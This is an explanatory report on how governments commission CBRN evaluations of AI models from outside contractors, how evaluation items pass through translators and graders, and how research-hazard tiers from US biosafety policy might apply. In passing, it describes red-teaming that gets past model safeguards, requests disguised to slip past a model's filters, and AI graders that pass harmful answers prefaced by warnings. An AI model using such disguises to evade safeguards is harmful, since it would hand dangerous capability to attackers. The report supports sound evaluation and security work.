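# Handling hazardous CBRN evaluation content when governments use outside contractors

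## What the evaluation material is and why governments buy it from outside

A CBRN evaluation tests how much an AI model could help someone make or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. AI companies run these evaluations on their own models, and governments run them too, sometimes before a model's release. Testers question the model directly, try to get past its safeguards, or give it to volunteers and measure what they achieve with it. The work produces a lot of written material, some of which would help people who want to make or use such weapons. Outside firms write much of this material under contract.

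### What a test produces

The simplest test is the automated benchmark, in which software sends a model a fixed set of questions and scores the responses. Common practices are still being developed. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology took comments on draft guidance until 31 March 2026, according to its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. An evaluation item is a question or task together with whatever a grader needs to mark the response. Multiple-choice items need an answer key, and free-form items need a rubric, which is a list of scoring criteria. For a practical question, a useful rubric has to state what a competent person would do and which mistakes would make the attempt fail.

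A score is hard to interpret on its own, so evaluators also collect expert baselines, which are the results of qualified scientists on the same items. If a second AI model does the grading, someone must check its grades against those of human experts. This check produces another set of documents that pairs real model responses with an expert's grade for each.

Red-teaming is less scripted. Testers play an adversary, and the transcripts record what they typed, what the model produced and which approaches got past its safeguards. Signature Science, a Texas consulting firm, does this work with its own chemical and biological threat experts. According to IC News' *NIST CAISI awards Signature Science BOA*, these experts correct flawed science in the model's responses and flag responses containing information that is hard to find elsewhere and could help a malicious person. The flags would let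 a reader find those responses without searching the rest of the file.

The third family of tests is human uplift studies, which measure how access to AI changes human performance, using a randomised controlled trial or a similar method (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026). In one such trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), 153 people with little laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks on five laboratory tasks. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or large language models (LLMs, the technology behind chatbots) from three leading companies, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Participants used computers provided by the study and could read online forums but not post to them.

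A study like that needs a protocol that sets out the tasks, their order, the materials and the standard for success. If the tasks were dangerous, the protocol would teach readers how to do them. This is one reason evaluators use proxy tasks, which require the same skills but are harmless, so the protocol teaches only ordinary biology.

Some uplift studies need no laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on eight sets of biosecurity-relevant tasks. Those with access to language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The assisted novices also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert baselines. Models working alone often did better than the assisted novices, which suggests that the raw model outputs in the stored results may hold more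 correct material than anything the participants wrote.

Official guidance on uplift studies lags behind the studies. NIST published a first draft on 24 November 2026 and is taking comments until 22 February 2027. *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (NIST, 2026) announced the draft. "SI", for super intelligence, is the current US administration's term for AI.

The work starts with threat models, which are documents describing who might attempt an attack, what would stand in the way, and where an AI model could remove an obstacle. It ends with reports on what each AI model could and could not do.

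### Why the answers can be worse than the questions

The general name for the danger, "information hazard," comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines it as a risk that comes from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that could cause harm or help someone cause it.

A transcript of a model answering hard technical questions mixes correct statements with confident mistakes, and a reader without training cannot tell which is which. That uncertainty is a real obstacle for a would-be attacker. An answer key, a rubric, or a column of expert marks beside the model's responses removes it, because it gives the reader specialists' judgment of what is correct.

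Bostrom's finer categories help to sort the rest of the material. A *data hazard* comes from specific details, such as a blueprint. An *attention hazard* comes from pointing to something, even something already published, because an adversary must search a huge number of possible ways to do harm and a pointer shortens that search. A question without its answer is usually an attention hazard because it reveals that experts thought the subject worth asking about. The answer key adds a data hazard by supplying the specific details.

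A list of what a model got right can be hazardous even if it contains no technical content, because it shows which subjects the model is reliable on, and anyone with access to the model can then ask about them. The list becomes less useful if the developer later strengthens the model's safeguards, but it stays useful if the weights are free to download, because nobody can recall the old version.

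Threat models carry a similar risk. Bostrom observes that the better defenders focus on their greatest vulnerabilities, the more useful their conclusions become to an enemy. This applies closely to a careful account of where an attacker would get stuck and what would help him get past that point.

Evaluators also create hazardous information that did not previously exist in writing. NIST wanted contractors to test, among other capabilities, whether a model can pass on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that scientists pick up at the bench and seldom write down. Someone has to write that knowledge down in order to grade the model's answers.

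Bostrom argues that fresh discussion of an idea can draw attention to it even when the idea is already public, as most of this science arguably is. The point is stronger for a set of items that experts have selected and checked, because the collection may be sensitive even if each item is harmless, a problem known as compilation. Bostrom declines to estimate how common or serious these harms are, or how they compare with the benefits of knowledge, and he warns that clumsy secrecy can show people what is worth stealing. His paper explains why an answer key deserves more care than a question list, but how much more has to be judged item by item, and sometimes a question that sets out a detailed scenario gives away more than the single letter that answers it.

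### Who does the work: three governments

**United Kingdom.** The AI Security Institute (AISI, formerly the AI Safety Institute) buys through its parent ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). It began with a £400,000 contract for automated chemistry and biology benchmarks, which the professional services firm Deloitte won over three other bidders in July 2024 (DSIT, *AI Safety Institute*, 2024).

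That August, DSIT issued a larger tender, *AISI Chem/Bio LLM Evaluations* (2024), for twelve months of work, extendable by six, including calibration of automated graders and support for human uplift studies. The department said all the institute's biological evaluation research would be based on peaceful applications of biology. Deloitte won again. DSIT received three bids and concluded the £950,000 contract on 10 February 2025, according to its *AISI ChemBio* (2025). With detailed guidance from the institute, the supplier writes questions or tasks, develops the rubrics, and provides expert baselines and grading, so it holds nearly every sensitive document that a benchmark can generate.

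DSIT expected Deloitte to subcontract about 9% of the contract, or about £85,500, for wet-lab studies (work with real materials at a bench). This makes Deloitte the prime contractor, the firm that holds the contract with the government and is responsible for its subcontractors. DSIT did not name the subcontractors in the award notice. The public notices also don't show how much weight DSIT gave security when it chose Deloitte. In the tender, DSIT stated that price was not the only criterion and that the others were in the procurement documents, but in the award notice it listed only price.

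With its extension, a contract of that length would have run out in August 2026. That June, DSIT (2026) gave Avella Security a short-term contract to continue security and programme delivery support at the institute. The department did not tie that work to CBRN testing, but the contract shows that contractors can also look after an evaluator's security.

**United States.** The US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its job is to lead *unclassified* evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, including those related to biosecurity and chemical weapons. So the secrecy rules for weapons work inside government do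 not automatically cover what outside suppliers write.

In a market-research notice with a deadline of 13 November 2024, NIST set out what it might buy:

- question-and-answer sets for automated testing of chemical and biological capabilities
- red-teaming of those capabilities and their national security implications
- human uplift studies, using "peaceful proxy" tasks in laboratories
- evaluations before and after a model's release
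- new assessment methods, including automated benchmarks grounded in the results of uplift studies
- methods for assessing the biological design capabilities of general-purpose and specialised models

A contractor could take on one or more of these. The fifth item creates a separate chain of custody, because whoever builds the benchmark needs the detailed results of the uplift study.

NIST's *Develop Evaluations and Benchmarks for Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities* (2025) lists the five suppliers NIST chose on 14 August 2025: Battelle Memorial Institute, a research organisation in Ohio; Deloitte Consulting; Frontier Design Group of Virginia; SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation in Massachusetts; and Signature Science. The total ceiling was $3 million. The first period ran to 17 August 2026, with four one-year options after it.

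These are basic ordering agreements, which set terms in advance without committing the government to any particular purchase. NIST commits money when it places a task order. Federal Compass' *AI Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities BOA*, an entry in a contract-tracking service, shows one such order to SecureBio, for $331,800, effective 17 October 2025. Suppliers need not work on government premises. NIST listed its campus in Gaithersburg, Maryland, as the place of performance, but Signature Science announced that it would do its work in Austin, Texas, and Charlottesville, Virginia.

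**European Union.** The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, has legal powers that the other two bodies' contracts do not mention. Under the AI Act, it can evaluate a model, and the Commission can then ask the provider to reduce a risk or restrict the model's availability. The Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* tender sought outside contractors to support that enforcement. It has six lots, and Lot 1 covers CBRN risks. The contractors run workshops on risk modelling, write risk scenarios and thresholds, bring existing public evaluations into the framework, and build new evaluation tools that stay "private to the Commission". They also carry out red-teaming and uplift studies on request.

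FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, announced on 2 February 2026 that it leads the winning group (*FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, 2026). Its partners are SecureBio, for biological threats, and SaferAI, for risk modelling and governance. The subcontractors are GovAI for threat modelling, Nemesys Insights for CBRN threats and Equistamp for evaluation engineering. The work is to last three years. A procurement adviser's 2025 post, *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, put the CBRN lot at €1.8 million. That figure is approximate, since the estimate for the whole tender had risen to €9.33 million by July 2025, according to *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a listing of the notice on the Romanian site licitatia.ro.

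Six organisations share a budget of roughly €600,000 a year. At least two of them, GovAI and Nemesys Insights, have the stated role of providing expertise in threats but have no direct contract with the Commission. The same adviser passed on a reading of the tender in which the rules on eligible countries do not apply to subcontractors, though subcontractors must still pass sanctions and exclusion checks. This reading is weak evidence because it came from an AI-generated summary. If it is right, a subcontractor could be based in a country whose firms could not have bid.

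### One supplier, several governments

SecureBio (2026) describes its EU work as its second major government contract for biological evaluations, after the American one. For the Commission it will develop custom evaluations, run studies that compare AI models with human experts, and adapt its existing tests, including the Virology Capabilities Test. One organisation can therefore hold two governments' items, answer keys and baselines, so a single break-in or careless employee could expose both sets, and neither government controls all of the risk to its own material. This overlap is not evidence of how well or badly SecureBio separates and protects what it holds.

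Other overlaps are looser. Deloitte's British firm works for AISI, and its American consulting firm has one of the NIST agreements. SaferAI, a member of the EU consortium, won a £63,542.92 contract in October 2025 to review AISI's risk assessment methods (DSIT, *Justification*, 2025), though such a review need not involve any evaluation items. Still, the same small group of organisations appears repeatedly, mainly because few others could do the work.

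### Why buy it at all

Governments have trouble finding people qualified to do this work. When the American centre advertised for someone to evaluate biological AI models, NIST used a special hiring authority that it reserves for occupations with a "severe shortage of candidates". The field of contractors is narrow too. Under NIST's 2024 market-research notice, bidders needed technical staff with three to five years' experience in biology, chemistry or computing, as well as a record of assessing the chemical or biological capabilities of frontier AI models. Experience of assessing AI for healthcare or drug development did not count. DSIT gave the SaferAI contract to the only bidder, citing an absence of competition for technical reasons. Expert baselines make the shortage worse because they require several specialists to take the same test, and no small institute employs that many.

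The case for buying from outside to save time is more mixed. Models change quickly. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 and GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Government purchasing is slower. DSIT took about six months to get from its August 2024 tender to a contract, and NIST took nine from the close of its market research to its awards. The gain in speed comes once agreements are in place. NIST bought its evaluation work "on an as needed basis", in the words of its solicitation, *Develop Evaluations and Benchmarks for Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities*, and the SecureBio order took effect nine weeks after the agreements were in place. The drawback is that five firms have to be ready to receive sensitive work at short notice, whether or not any arrives.

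The remaining argument for buying from outside is independence, and the EU has the clearest need for it. A regulator that may restrict a company's product cannot base its case on the company's own tests, and a developer that obtained the questions in advance could train its model on them. Evaluation tools kept private from developers address both problems. But outside suppliers are only partly independent of developers. Signature Science has sold AI safety consulting since 2023, and AI developers as well as agencies seek such help. Because these specialists are scarce, they are likely to have more than one kind of client, so a government that hires them has to ask who else they work for as well as how they store its files.

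## How an item reaches translators and annotators

A dozen or more people may read an evaluation item between the day a government orders it and the day it is filed away. Governments publish little about how their own items pass from person to person, but public benchmarks show the usual steps. The table lists these steps for one free-form question and its rubric in a project that tests AI models in several languages.

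| Step | Who sees the question | Who sees the rubric | Copies left behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioned | Nobody yet, though officials and the supplier's managers see the threat model and list of topics | Nobody yet | The specification, in both organisations' files and email |
| Written | The author, usually a scientist | The author | Drafts, notes, and the logs of any AI model used to try out the question |
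| Reviewed | A second expert, an editor, perhaps an official | The same people | Earlier versions with comments |
| Translated | A translator and a bilingual reviewer for each language | The same people, if graders will work in that language | One file per language, plus text sent to any translation service |
| Back-translated | A translator or translation service, then a checker | The same people, if the rubric was translated | A second English version |
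| Run on a model | Engineers, and the company that hosts the model | Engineers, and the host of any AI grader | Logs at the evaluator and at each host |
| Graded | Human graders and whoever runs the annotation platform | The same people | Responses paired with grades |
| Reported | The report's writers and its first readers | Some of them | Examples in drafts and appendices |
| Archived | Whoever administers the storage | The same people | The master set, its backups, and anything above that nobody deleted |

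Officials settle much of this at the first step, when they choose how many languages to test, who will grade the responses and whose computers will run the model.

*ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) describes the middle steps in unusual detail. Scale AI, an American company that supplies data and testing for AI models, built this benchmark with the Korea AI Safety Institute to compare how models handle dangerous requests in English and Korean. Of its 1,235 tasks, 389 concern CBRN weapons or explosives (107 chemical, 85 biological, 77 radiological or nuclear, 120 explosives). Each task has a request designed to draw out harmful content, a harmless request on a similar subject, and a rubric of one to seven yes-or-no questions about the response.

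Scale AI's own experts wrote 496 of the tasks. The other 739 came from FORTRESS, the company's earlier English benchmark, so most of the items had already been stored in an earlier project's files. Authors refined their requests by trying them on commercial AI models, and they had to switch models for each new request so that the set did not become tuned to one of them. This is good practice for a benchmark, but several AI companies therefore received draft text before any translator did.

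### Why test in other languages

In *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, gives reasons for translating evaluations. It points out that attackers do not all write in English, while developers rarely do safety training in other languages, and then only in a few widely used ones. Some technical knowledge is also easier to find in other languages, so an English test may understate what a model can supply.

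The published measurements support testing in more languages, but they don't show that models are always less safe outside English. *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested ten models on the same 500 prompts in twelve South Asian languages, covering subjects such as caste, religion, politics and health misinformation. A model's responses received the same safety label in all twelve languages for only 12.8% of prompts.

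That figure sounds worse than it is, because a prompt counts as a disagreement if even one of its twelve labels differs. If each label independently had an 85% chance of matching the usual one for its prompt, all twelve would match only about 14% of the time. Some of the disagreement comes from the AI model that assigned the labels. Its agreement with human annotators was 0.64, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

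In the Korean benchmark, the effect was mostly reversed. Across 14 models, the Korean versions scored about 10 points lower for harm than the English ones on a 100-point scale, and 7.9 points lower on the CBRN and explosives tasks. The researchers had tuned their requests against American models, so translation may have stopped some of the tricks from working. When the researchers removed the tricks and asked directly, closed models complied less often in Korean than in English, by an average of 4.5 percentage points, but open-source models complied more often, by 6 points.

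Lee and colleagues also repeated an older test with 13 models in ten languages. Unsafe responses were slightly more common in languages with little training text (24.5%) than in well-resourced ones (22.2%), a difference that could be chance, but one small open model had a gap of 17.4 points. Evaluators can't tell from English results which model will have such a gap, so they have to check again when a new model comes out, and they reuse the same items each time.

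### What a translator has to see

Blacking out the hazardous part of an item removes context that the translator needs, and that part is usually the one being tested. A technical question depends on exact terms, conditions and the order of events. For example, the English word "solution" can mean a liquid or the answer to a problem, and a translator working into a language with a separate word for each has to know which is meant. A wrong choice can make a hard question easy or impossible to answer. In a rubric, it can lead a grader to fail a correct response.

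*HealMed* (2026), a medical benchmark in nine languages, suggests how much small translation errors can affect scores. Two bilingual medical experts compared every machine-translated item with the English and corrected it where necessary. They rated the machine translations an average of 4.72 out of 5 for accuracy. Yet on multiple-choice and logical-inference questions, the corrections moved models' scores up or down by an average of 3.8 percentage points in Swahili, 4.9 in Thai and 5.8 in Zulu. Shifts of that size could matter if a model scores close to a government's threshold for concern.

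This evidence is indirect, because it concerns ordinary medicine and nobody tested how translators would have done with parts of the text hidden. But the experts could only find the errors by reading the full original beside the full translation, so a CBRN project that wants the same quality needs people who can read both in full.

Some parts of an item could stay hidden from translators. Numbers, for example, usually stay the same in translation. The prime contractor can keep the answer key to a multiple-choice question, since a translator needs to see all the options but doesn't need to know which one is right. A rubric can stay in English if the graders are bilingual. Vocabulary is harder to hide. In a joint exercise by several governments' AI institutes, translators had to leave technical terms in English unless they were sure of the official equivalent, so they first had to recognise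 the terms. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) also warn in *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* that leaving English names in translated prompts produces mixed-language text, which weakens the safety test.

The Frontier Model Forum prefers items written from scratch in each language, because translated ones read unnaturally and can miss dangers that have no English counterpart. This would reduce the need for translators when items are written, but an English-speaking official would then need one to review a question written in Korean.

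The Forum also says that each language requires people with native fluency and deep knowledge of the weapons field, and few people have both. A supplier may have to choose between a scientist who speaks the language and a professional translator who knows little science. The scientist will make fewer errors but will also understand exactly how useful the document would be to an attacker. The translator may not understand this, which makes deliberate misuse less likely but perhaps makes carelessness more likely.

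### Translators and their tools

Scale AI chose professional translators, all native Korean speakers with proven skill in translation and cultural adaptation. They held degrees, some of them doctorates, in business, science and engineering, law or linguistics. Their training covered the project's quality standards, how to opt in to sensitive content, and support for their wellbeing. The published criteria cover language and education but not security. However, Scale AI kept its full internal instructions private, so it may have made checks that the paper doesn't mention.

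Of the 389 CBRN and explosives tasks, 215 had no tie to a particular country, so translators put the harmful request, the harmless request and the rubric directly into Korean. This took 10 to 25 minutes per task. The other 174 mentioned things like American agencies or places. For these, translators found Korean equivalents in a reference guide, translated the adapted text, and then translated it back into English to check the meaning, which took 30 to 60 minutes per task. Some requests were partly disguised to hide their meaning from a model's filters. Translators restored the plain text, which meant they could read the full request, then translated it and disguised it again.

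Each simpler task had two versions and each adapted task had four, so 389 tasks became 1,126 versions. For the experiment with direct requests, an AI model shortened each harmful request to a sentence or two, and human annotators reviewed the results. This doubled the total to 2,252 versions, and the new ones did not disguise the harmful request.

Scale AI wanted a benchmark based on human work for quality reasons, so it barred its contributors from using AI tools to write or evaluate prompts. The ban would also have kept translators from pasting hazardous text into a chatbot, but the company later sent the same text to commercial AI services to run the tests.

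Other projects rely on machine translation from the start. *The "Knowledge-Behavior Gap" in Cultural Taboo Safety of Large Language Models* (2026), a benchmark on cultural taboos, put every item through Google's translation service, translated the results back into English and checked them by hand. This practice is safe with harmless text, but it becomes dangerous if a supplier's staff bring the habit to a CBRN contract.

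Government institutes have used translation services too. In the joint exercise, institutes and government offices from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom tested two freely downloadable models in ten languages. They produced over 6,000 newly translated prompts using a mix of human and machine translation, which native speakers then checked. The five categories were privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime, and jailbreaking (attempts to get around a model's safeguards). There was no CBRN category, although *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), an early summary by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, listed chemical and biological capabilities among the areas where such testing matters most.

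Canada's institute handled Cantonese and Farsi. "To maintain data security", its staff used Microsoft's Bing Translator inside Excel, and a native speaker then reviewed the text. This is a mild precaution, because Bing Translator is an online service run by an outside company, but it was adequate for prompts from public benchmarks. The Cantonese output repeatedly switched to Mandarin and needed heavy correction, so a person still had to read the material. A CBRN project that worked this way would expose its items to both a translator and a technology company.

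The Frontier Model Forum warns of this problem when it says that multilingual work multiplies "the surface area for leakage". The three routes it names are translators, machine translation services, and annotation platforms that nobody has vetted for such content. Export law can also restrict which foreign translators may read an item. The Forum cites no actual leak and does not quantify the risk. It bases its warning on the number of places the text goes, and the public projects support this.

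Back-translation produces a second English version with the same hazardous meaning in different words, so if it leaks, a search for the original wording may not find it. The Forum describes a related problem in AI training data, where leaked test items are harder to detect after translation.

### Running the test and grading it

Testing most of the models in the Korean benchmark meant sending each request to a commercial service, such as those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Four Korean models ran on local hardware, so their requests stayed in house. A government testing a closed model usually can't do this, because the developer or a cloud company runs the model. The Frontier Model Forum also recommends testing the bare model separately from the finished product, to find out whether a failure lies in the model or in the filters around it. Testing both requires a second run and creates a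 second set of logs.

Grading also exposed the rubrics to more AI models. Three models, one run locally and two commercial services, each received the request, the response and the rubric questions, and judged the response by majority vote. Another model, made by Google, sorted every rubric question by type of harm.

Human graders still have to check the AI ones. Lee and colleagues had two people label a sample of 97 tasks in 266 versions, nearly 1,500 rubric judgments in all. CBRN and explosives was the hardest area for the AI graders. The best one scored 0.807 there, on a measure where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.891 for political violence. The AI graders also agreed less with humans on Korean text than on the original English. Human graders are therefore most useful on translated CBRN responses, which are also the ones a government would most like to keep from extra readers.

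The joint exercise had the same problem with harmless material. Human annotators disagreed with the AI grader on more than 5% of responses in six of the ten languages, including 18.9% in Japanese. Most often, they disagreed because the AI grader had accepted a response that began with a warning but then gave the harmful content.

Singapore's institute ran the tests in all ten languages and sent the results to the other institutes in annotation spreadsheets. Each row held a prompt, the model's response, the AI grader's verdict and reasons, and space for the human annotator's verdict and comments. With CBRN items, a completed sheet would be one of the most dangerous files in the project, and copies would exist in several countries. Each country may also involve more than one organisation. According to the Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025),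 Australia drew on researchers from five outside bodies, though some of them may not have handled the prompts.

Most languages in the exercise had few annotators, and the Farsi observations came from a single evaluator. Vij and colleagues consider this a weakness and recommend a more diverse group whose members check each other's work. That is sound advice for public prompts. With hazardous items, each additional checker makes the scores more reliable but also increases the risk of a leak.

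*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes an uplift study by Amazon and Nemesys Insights, the firm that also supplies threat expertise to the EU consortium. Non-experts wrote attack plans with and without help from an AI model. Technical experts scored the science at each stage of a plan, operational experts scored the attacker's chances of avoiding capture, and both groups judged whether the whole attack would succeed. A version in several languages would need both kinds of expert in each language, or translators for the plans.

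### What gets published and what stays on file

A report can give scores without showing any items, but writers like to include examples. The annex to the joint exercise's report handles this sensibly. It prints sample prompts with good and bad responses, and where a bad response turns harmful, a short note replaces the rest. The Frontier Model Forum similarly recommends that evaluators publish their methods and overall results but keep sensitive items private.

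Scale AI released 791 of the 1,235 tasks in full, including the harmful requests and the rubrics, so that other researchers could reproduce and extend the work. It withheld the other 444 tasks and its internal instructions for authors and translators, saying the instructions contained proprietary procedures and details of its platform.

The parent benchmark, Scale Labs' *FORTRESS*, was divided in a similar way. It has 1,010 prompts, 500 of them public, and uses only unclassified information. Scale AI says it keeps a private set to prevent contamination, which happens when a model trains on questions later used to test it. A company worried only about contamination can publish any half of its items, but one worried about misuse has to decide item by item which are safe to release.

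Nobody can take back a published item. The 500 public prompts are already available from a second source, Inspect Evals' *FORTRESS*. It is part of the UK institute's open library, which lets anyone run the prompts against a model with a few commands.

Private items also accumulate. The Forum advises evaluators to replace their test sets regularly because questions become less useful as they leak into training data. A retired question may be useless as a test but still just as helpful to an attacker. Evaluators may want to keep retired questions to compare new models with old ones, so the archive grows with each replacement unless someone is responsible for deleting them.

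### Adding up the exposure

Each added language increases the risk because more people see the items. Suppose a government has 400 items in ten languages, with a translator, a reviewer and a grader for each language. If all 30 people see every item, there are 12,000 person-item exposures.

Now suppose that each person has a 0.5% chance of leaking the material in a given year, whether on purpose or by accident, and that these chances are independent. The chance that nobody leaks is 0.995 multiplied by itself 30 times, so the chance of at least one leak is

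1 − 0.995^30 ≈ 14%.

The 0.5% is an assumption that does not come from any record of leaks, and the result depends heavily on it. At 0.1% per person the chance of a leak falls to about 3%, and at 2% it rises to about 45%. The risk also grows over time, because people remember what they read and may keep copies. If the 0.5% applied every year, the chance of at least one leak over three years would be about 36%.

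The number of items determines how much a leak would reveal, but it does not enter the formula. When everyone sees every item, any one person can leak the whole set. Splitting the items among people would prevent this.

The formula also omits the authors, the officials, the engineers and the companies that host the models. It assumes independence, which fails if all 30 people use the same annotation platform, because one break-in could expose everything however careful they are.

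The workload alone does not require so many people. At the pace of the Korean project, one translator could translate 400 items into one language in between 67 and 400 hours, or about two to ten working weeks. The other two people for each language catch the translator's mistakes and grade the responses. If one person per language did both jobs, 20 people would see the items and the yearly chance of a leak would fall to about 9.5%, but nobody independent would be left to notice that person's errors.

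## Deciding how hazardous an item is: research policy and hazard tiers

An official needs to know how much harm an item could do before deciding which translators and graders should see it. In a hazard review, a reviewer judges how far the item would help an attacker and assigns it a tier, which determines who may read it and how they must store it.

The closest published precedent is US policy on dual use research of concern (DURC), meaning life science research whose results someone could readily misuse to cause serious harm. Scientists and officials working under this policy have had to decide how dangerous a piece of information is and who should have it, although the policy was never meant for AI evaluations. Officials have rewritten it several times since 2012, most recently in July 2026.

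### What a reviewer asks

The United States Government's (2024) guidance for its 2024 policy has the most detailed set of questions, which are still useful although the policy has lapsed. Reviewers at a research institution looked at the project proposal, progress reports, earlier review results, similar published work and the scientist's own assessment. For an evaluation item, the equivalent file would hold the question, the answer key or rubric, the author's sources, and the part of the threat model explaining why the question is worth asking. That part is sensitive too, so the reviewer would see more of the sensitive material than almost anyone else on the project.

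The guidance treats information as more worrying if it is novel or combines known information in a novel way. A rubric that records a scientist's unpublished bench experience may add a lot of new information, whereas a question adapted from a textbook adds very little.

Specificity matters because the official definition of DURC covers results that people could misuse "with no, or only minor, modification". Learning the exact conditions may spare someone most of the work they would still have to do if they knew only the general principle.

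The reviewer also asks whether the item fills a gap for an attacker. Under the guidance, the reviewer considers how much skill the misuse would take, whether the equipment is expensive or hard to get, and whether the information would make it easier for an unsophisticated person to cause harm. If the information is useful only in combination with something else, the reviewer also considers whether that other thing is readily available. The reviewer needs the threat model for this assessment because a precise answer about a step that attackers would find easy is less dangerous than a vaguer one about the step where they usually fail.

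A reviewer should also consider how easily someone could find the information elsewhere. In 2024 that mostly meant searching the scientific literature. Now the reviewer should also put the question to a good, free, downloadable AI model on a computer that sends no data out. If the model reliably answers correctly, the answer key adds less information, though it still confirms that the model's answer is right.

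Finally, the reviewer considers how bad the result could be and whether vaccines, drugs or other countermeasures would limit it. The guidance asks for a qualitative judgement rather than a score. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress, some researchers doubt that anyone can reliably weigh the risks and benefits of such work, because data are missing and people differ in how much risk they accept. Others reply that many fields assess risks with incomplete data. Both points apply to evaluation items. Even careful reviewers will sometimes disagree, so the procedure needs a rule for those cases. The safest is to use the higher tier until a third person has reviewed the item.

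Under the 2024 policy, scientists first assessed their own work, a review body at their institution checked the assessment, and the agency funding the research verified the result. The same sequence would suit evaluation items. The item's author would propose a tier, another expert would review it, and a government official would decide. The supplier should probably not make the final decision, because strict handling costs money and a supplier paid a fixed price would save money by assigning a lower tier.

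Review also exposes the items to more people. In the earlier example of 30 readers, adding a review panel of five who read everything would raise the yearly chance of a leak from about 14% to about 16%. That increase seems acceptable if the panel's grades then keep the worst items away from most of the 30.

The 2024 guidance offered a set of options for sharing information that works much like a tier system, though the tiers were not numbered. An institution could publish results in full, publish them with added context, withhold particular details, share the results only with selected people, or not share them at all. It could also delay their release.

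### Redaction and restricted sharing: the H5N1 papers

More than a decade earlier, the US government had tried two of those options: withholding details and sharing with selected people. In 2011, two teams funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH) reported that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for people. Ron Fouchier led the team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. They sent their papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

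The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, to review both papers. In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the main findings but leave out the details needed to repeat the experiments. Officials would set up a system to give the full versions to people with a legitimate need for them.

This turned out to be difficult because someone had to decide who qualified, including in the countries where bird flu was circulating, and find a way to stop those people from passing the papers on. Editors and peer reviewers had already read the manuscripts, and Fouchier had described his results at a conference in Malta that September. In February 2012, experts at a World Health Organization meeting concluded that publishing the papers in full, after a delay, would be better than publishing them in part.

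At the end of March the board considered revised versions and reversed itself. It voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's. Both appeared within three months, though Fouchier first needed an export licence from the Dutch government. One of the six dissenters, the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm, complained in a letter to NIH that officials had planned the meeting to produce that outcome.

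The board had changed its mind about more than redaction, so the reversal does not prove that redaction doesn't work, though people sometimes cite it as proof. The revised papers made it clearer that the viruses were less dangerous than some members had thought, and the board had also received a closed security briefing and new evidence on the public health benefits. The case therefore doesn't show how the board would have voted if the hazard had looked the same in March as in December.

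It does show that the review came too late. By the time the board met, the papers were finished and dozens of people knew what was in them. The 2024 guidance also advises scientists to start planning how to communicate their results when they propose the research, because this works better than waiting until publication. Hazard review of evaluations should therefore start when officials approve the list of topics, before anyone has written an answer key.

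Redaction also suits papers better than test items. Health officials can read a bird flu paper with its methods removed and still learn that the virus could adapt to mammals, but an evaluation item usually tests nothing once its technical detail is gone.

### US research policy from 2012 to 2026

The first DURC policy dates from 29 March 2012, while the board was meeting to reconsider the H5N1 papers. The table shows what followed.

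| Policy | Who had to comply | What it covered | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 DURC policy | Federal agencies that fund life science research | Seven kinds of experiment on 15 agents and toxins | Replaced |
| 2014 DURC policy | Institutions with federal life science funding that worked on those agents | The same experiments and agents, whoever paid for the work | Replaced |
| 2017 guidance on pandemic pathogens | Federal funding agencies | Research expected to create, transfer or use enhanced pathogens with pandemic potential | Replaced |
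| 2024 policy on DURC and pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential | Scientists, institutions and agencies involved in federally funded research | Nine experimental outcomes for a longer list of agents, and four for pandemic pathogens | Replaced |
| Executive Order 14292, May 2025 | Federal agencies | A suspension of funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, and an order to write a new policy | In force |
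| 2026 policy on high-risk life sciences research | Scientists and institutions with federal life science funding, and the agencies | Seven outcomes for any biological agent, and research involving countries or entities of concern | In force, though NIH had not issued its guidance by 16 November |

"Gain-of-function" research gives an organism a new or stronger ability. Policymakers use the term mainly for work that could make a pathogen more dangerous.

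Agencies have been slow to put these policies into practice. In October 2014 the White House paused funding for some gain-of-function work on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses, and NIH's infectious disease institute sent 18 letters to 14 institutions about projects it thought were affected. Guidance on how to review such work followed in January 2017. According to the Congressional Research Service, only the Department of Health and Human Services built a review process in response.

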